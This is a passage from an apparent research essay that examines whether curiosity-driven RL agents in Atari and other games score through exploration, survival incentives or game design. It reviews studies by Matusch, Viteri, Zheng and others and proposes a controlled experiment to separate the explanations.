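Matusch and colleagues collected data that test the designers' explanation more directly. They recorded 100 million frames of training for each of seven agents in Breakout, Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge. One agent acted at random and one did nothing. The other five trained on the score, on one of two curiosity rewards, or on the score plus one of those rewards.

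To measure how varied an agent's experience was, the researchers shrank every frame to 8 by 8 pixels with four brightness levels and computed the entropy of the resulting images. The entropy is high when an agent sees many different screens and spreads its time evenly among them. The table gives the entropy and the average points per time step for four of the agents.

| Agent | Breakout: points | Breakout: variety | Seaquest: points | Seaquest: variety | Montezuma: points | Montezuma: variety |
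|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.007 | 7.9 | 0.155 | 12.4 | 0.0003 | 7.2 |
| Pathak and colleagues' curiosity, no score | 0.070 | 16.2 | 0.179 | 16.7 | 0.0000 | 7.9 |
| RND, no score | 0.079 | 16.0 | 0.142 | 17.0 | 0.2163 | 8.4 |
| Score only | 0.058 | 15.1 | 0.764 | 12.7 | 0.0003 | 7.2 |

In Breakout, both curious agents earned about ten times as many points per step as random play, and more than the agent trained on the score. Greater variety came with more points, as the designers' explanation predicts.

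In Seaquest, a player can apparently score well without seeing much of the game, and seeing more of it doesn't ensure a higher score. The curious agents saw the most varied screens but scored at about the same rate as random play. The agent trained on the score saw hardly more variety than random play but earned about five times as many points.

Points per step are useful here because an agent that lives twice as long and scores at the same rate doubles its points per game but not its points per step. A curious Seaquest agent with a rate close to that of random play could therefore score more per game just by lasting longer. In Breakout the rate partly depends on survival, because each miss uses up steps before the next serve, and a player who lasts longer reaches the higher rows, where bricks are worth more.

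Matusch and colleagues also correlated the agents' scores with three measures of intrinsic motivation: the variety of screens, how much an agent could have learned about how the game works, and how much its actions influenced what it saw next. The correlations ranged from 0.48 to 0.91 in Breakout, from 0.22 to 0.61 in Seaquest and from 0.00 to 0.19 in Montezuma's Revenge. These figures are rough because there were only seven agents per game, one of which did nothing, and Matusch and colleagues say the correlations are not statistically significant. They also left episode length out of the comparison, so the high values in Breakout could come partly from survival.

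Pooling the three games with a Minecraft task gave a clearer result. The variety of an agent's screens correlated at 0.54 with its score, but at 0.89 with its similarity to human players, measured by the overlap between the screens it saw and those people saw. This supports part of the designers' explanation, since novelty seems to lead agents along the path people take through a game, whether or not that path earns many points. However, the overlap was small. Even the most human-like agents in Breakout shared only about 3.5% of the distinct screens with people. It is also unclear what instructions the human players had.

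### Would any fluctuating reward have worked?

The 2017 VizDoom experiments included a control to test whether any bonus that varies from step to step would keep an agent active enough to succeed. The researchers replaced the curiosity reward with random numbers, trying three types of distribution with a range of settings. The agents began 270 steps from the vest and also received the task's reward of 1 for reaching it. None of the agents with random rewards reached the vest, whereas the curious agent succeeded every time.

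This is good evidence that curiosity helped in the maze in a way that noise could not. It can't show whether Atari scores come from exploration or survival, because an incentive to survive would not help an agent find the vest in the maze. If the agent received the end-of-episode signal, noise with a high enough positive average would give it a reason to avoid the vest, as a curiosity reward can.

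In Breakout, the same noise and the same signal would give the agent a reason to keep returning the ball, so a random reward could fail completely in VizDoom and still produce a high score in Breakout. Random numbers that averaged zero would create no survival incentive in either game. A fair test in Atari would therefore need noise with the same average as the curiosity reward it replaced.

### Does maximising curiosity amount to exploring?

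*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) shows that even an agent that perfectly maximises its curiosity reward may not be exploring. The argument so far has depended on the assumption that an agent with a high curiosity reward is exploring, whatever its score.

They define exploration by what someone could learn from an agent's records about actions it never took. One way of acting explores at least as well as another if someone with only the first agent's records could generate records like the second agent's. The same method of generating them must work in every world that might be the real one.

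Their main example is a machine with an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and playing with its display. Inspecting reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display switched off. Playing turns on the display, which shows digits and colours according to a random rule the agent already knows. The agent can observe the alarm in both cases. Inspecting is better exploration because the agent can then simulate the display, whereas an agent that chose the display can't rule out a later ring, however long the alarm has been silent.

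An agent rewarded for surprisal, the measure behind Burda and colleagues' squared error, always chooses the display. The display changes every second step, and each change adds one bit of surprisal because the new colour is random. With a discount factor of 0.99, this totals about 50 bits. An agent that inspects can expect at most 3 bits, 2 from the startup reading and 1 from the alarm. A reward based on visit counts leads to the same choice if the agent plans far enough ahead, and so does a reward for influence over future observations.

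This is a precise version of the noisy-TV problem. Even an agent that has a perfect model of the display's randomness still chooses the display over learning something, so more training or a better forward model would not help.

Rewarding changes in the agent's beliefs avoids this trap but can favor actions that teach the agent less. Suppose 16 worlds are equally likely, and four yes-or-no facts determine which one is real. One action reveals all four facts at once, while another reveals three of them one at a time and never reveals the fourth. If the reward is the total change in the probabilities the agent assigns to the 16 worlds, the first action earns 15/16 for the real world and 1/16 for each of the other 15, or 1.875 in all. Each fact revealed separately halves the number of possible worlds and earns 1, so the second action earns 3.

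Information gain, which measures how much the agent's uncertainty falls, gives the right answer in both examples as long as the agent discounts future rewards. Viteri and colleagues also prove a more general result for an agent that considers a finite number of possible worlds and gives each some chance of being real. If the agent maximises total information gain without discounting, it never chooses a way of acting that another strictly beats at exploration.

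These results concern perfect maximisers, so we can infer little from them about how agents behave during training. An agent may gather plenty of useful experience before it settles on the display. Atari games also contain less pure randomness than the alarm machine, although sticky actions add some. The alarm example therefore shows that a high curiosity reward is not enough to establish that the 2018 agents explored, though it doesn't show that they failed to. Researchers need a separate measure of exploration, such as the rooms or states an agent visits.

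Rewards that look sound in theory can produce weak explorers in practice. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* trained agents on entropy or information gain in the survival game Crafter, with 13 agents for each reward. Adults who played for up to 20 minutes, with no stated goal and no visible score, explored better than these agents on every measure. Agents trained on a hand-written reward also did better than the entropy and information-gain agents on most measures. A million steps of training may be too few for agents to approach the behaviour that the theory describes.

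In *Minding Motivation*, Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025) examined where agents go when they receive an intrinsic reward in addition to the task's reward. They trained agents in five MiniGrid mazes, ten times for each combination of maze and reward, and compared them with agents that had only the task's reward. They included mazes that these baseline agents could solve so that they would have normal behaviour to compare with.

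In FourRooms, where the start and the goal move between episodes, agents with intrinsic rewards covered about as much of the maze as the baseline agents but were less successful at reaching the goal. They spent much of their time in the starting room and the rooms next to it. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues think the intrinsic reward distracted the agents. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so a survival incentive might also have contributed, but only if the intrinsic return stopped there too.

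In RedBlueDoors, curious agents solved the task in all ten runs and baseline agents in eight, again with very similar coverage. Luck is a more likely cause of the difference than curiosity, because the experimenters had multiplied the curiosity reward by 0.000001 in this maze, so it could hardly have steered the agents.

The same problem affects their measure of how far two agents differ in where they spend their time, which runs from 0 for identical behaviour to 2 for no overlap. For curiosity, it was 0.77 in RedBlueDoors and 0.76 in FourRooms, even though the curiosity reward had 50,000 times the weight in FourRooms. Two baseline agents with different random seeds might differ by just as much. The coverage result in FourRooms is more informative and suggests that adding a curiosity reward doesn't always make an agent explore more widely. However, MiniGrid is much simpler than Atari, and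 all these agents had a task to pursue.

### Has anyone tested survival alone?

*On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) includes something close to a survival baseline for Atari. In 15 games, agents received a constant "live bonus" of 0.01 at every step in addition to the score, and each lost life counted as the end of an episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bonus for staying alive forever was worth 1, the same as a single scoring event after clipping.

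Zheng and colleagues compared the live bonus with their own method, in which a second network learns an intrinsic reward that helps the agent score. The learned reward beat training on the score alone in all 15 games, and it beat the live bonus in all but Space Invaders and Asterix. The live bonus must therefore also have improved on the score alone in those two games. The comparison may understate how much a live bonus can help, because they chose its size using only two games, Amidar and Ms. Pac-Man, but plotted their own method's results with the best settings they found.

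Since these agents also received the score, the experiment can't show how well an agent would play if survival were its only aim. Zheng and colleagues also tested simulated robots. They state that a live bonus alone "would completely fail" for these robots because nothing would encourage them to move forward, but they didn't report a run to confirm this. In Hopper, a robot that stood still could earn some points because the score also counts staying upright.

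### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A full test would train agents under five conditions in each of the 48 Atari games from the 2018 study.

| Reward | End-of-episode signal | Restart after game over | What the scores would measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | Withheld | Usual opening | The 2018 result |
| Curiosity | Kept | Usual opening | Curiosity plus any task leak |
| Constant +1 | Kept | Usual opening | Survival alone |
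| Constant +1 | Withheld | Usual opening | Learning with nothing to aim for |
| Curiosity | Withheld | Varied states | Curiosity without a dull restart |

With three runs per condition, this comes to 720 training runs, compared with 288 for the two kinds of features in the original 48-game study. The experiment is large but uses ordinary methods. The code that Burda and colleagues released trains a reward-free agent on Breakout with a single command, and most of the other conditions would only require changing the reward and how the algorithm uses the signal.

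If a constant-reward agent with the signal matched the 2018 score in some game, survival would be enough to explain that score. The match wouldn't prove that the curious agent got its points that way, so the experimenters should also record episode lengths and points per step. A curious agent that reached the same score in much shorter games would have found another way to earn it. If the curious agent instead scored far higher than both constant-reward agents, seeking novelty must have led it to points. This result seems likely in Mario, which could be added to the 48 games.

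Comparing the two curiosity conditions that use the usual opening would show the effect of the signal. If the score is higher with the signal, the difference would indicate how much the task leak helps in that game. A lower score could mean that the signal made the agent too cautious or discouraged it from finishing something that ends the episode.

A constant reward without the signal gives every policy the same return, so in theory the agent should learn nothing. But it may not behave like an agent that picks actions at random. The 2018 algorithm rescales the advantages in every batch to a standard spread, which would turn tiny errors in the value estimates into full-sized updates, and the policy could drift into repeating a few actions. This condition is therefore a better baseline than random play. If such an agent beat random play in many games, the 2018 tally of wins over random play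 would mean much less. The experimenters would also have to switch off reward rescaling in the constant-reward runs, because a constant reward has almost no spread to divide by.

To vary the restarts, researchers could save states from earlier play and begin each new game from one of them, with all lives restored. They should still measure final scores from the usual opening, since some saved states would put the agent closer to easy points. If these agents died sooner and scored less than the 2018 agents, the dull opening had been helping the 2018 agents survive and score. A higher score would be harder to interpret, because starting in many different places also gives an agent more varied practice.

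None of these conditions tests the designers' explanation, because designers made all 48 games. Matusch and colleagues point out that each of their environments has only one predefined task, which limits what anyone can learn from the score. Researchers could address this by writing several new scoring rules for the same game. In Seaquest, for example, one rule might award points for time spent near the sea floor and another for the number of trips to the surface. If designers arrange novelty to follow progress, curious agents should beat random play by more on the official score than on most of the invented ones. The agents never receive any score, so researchers could apply the new rules to recordings of their games without further training.
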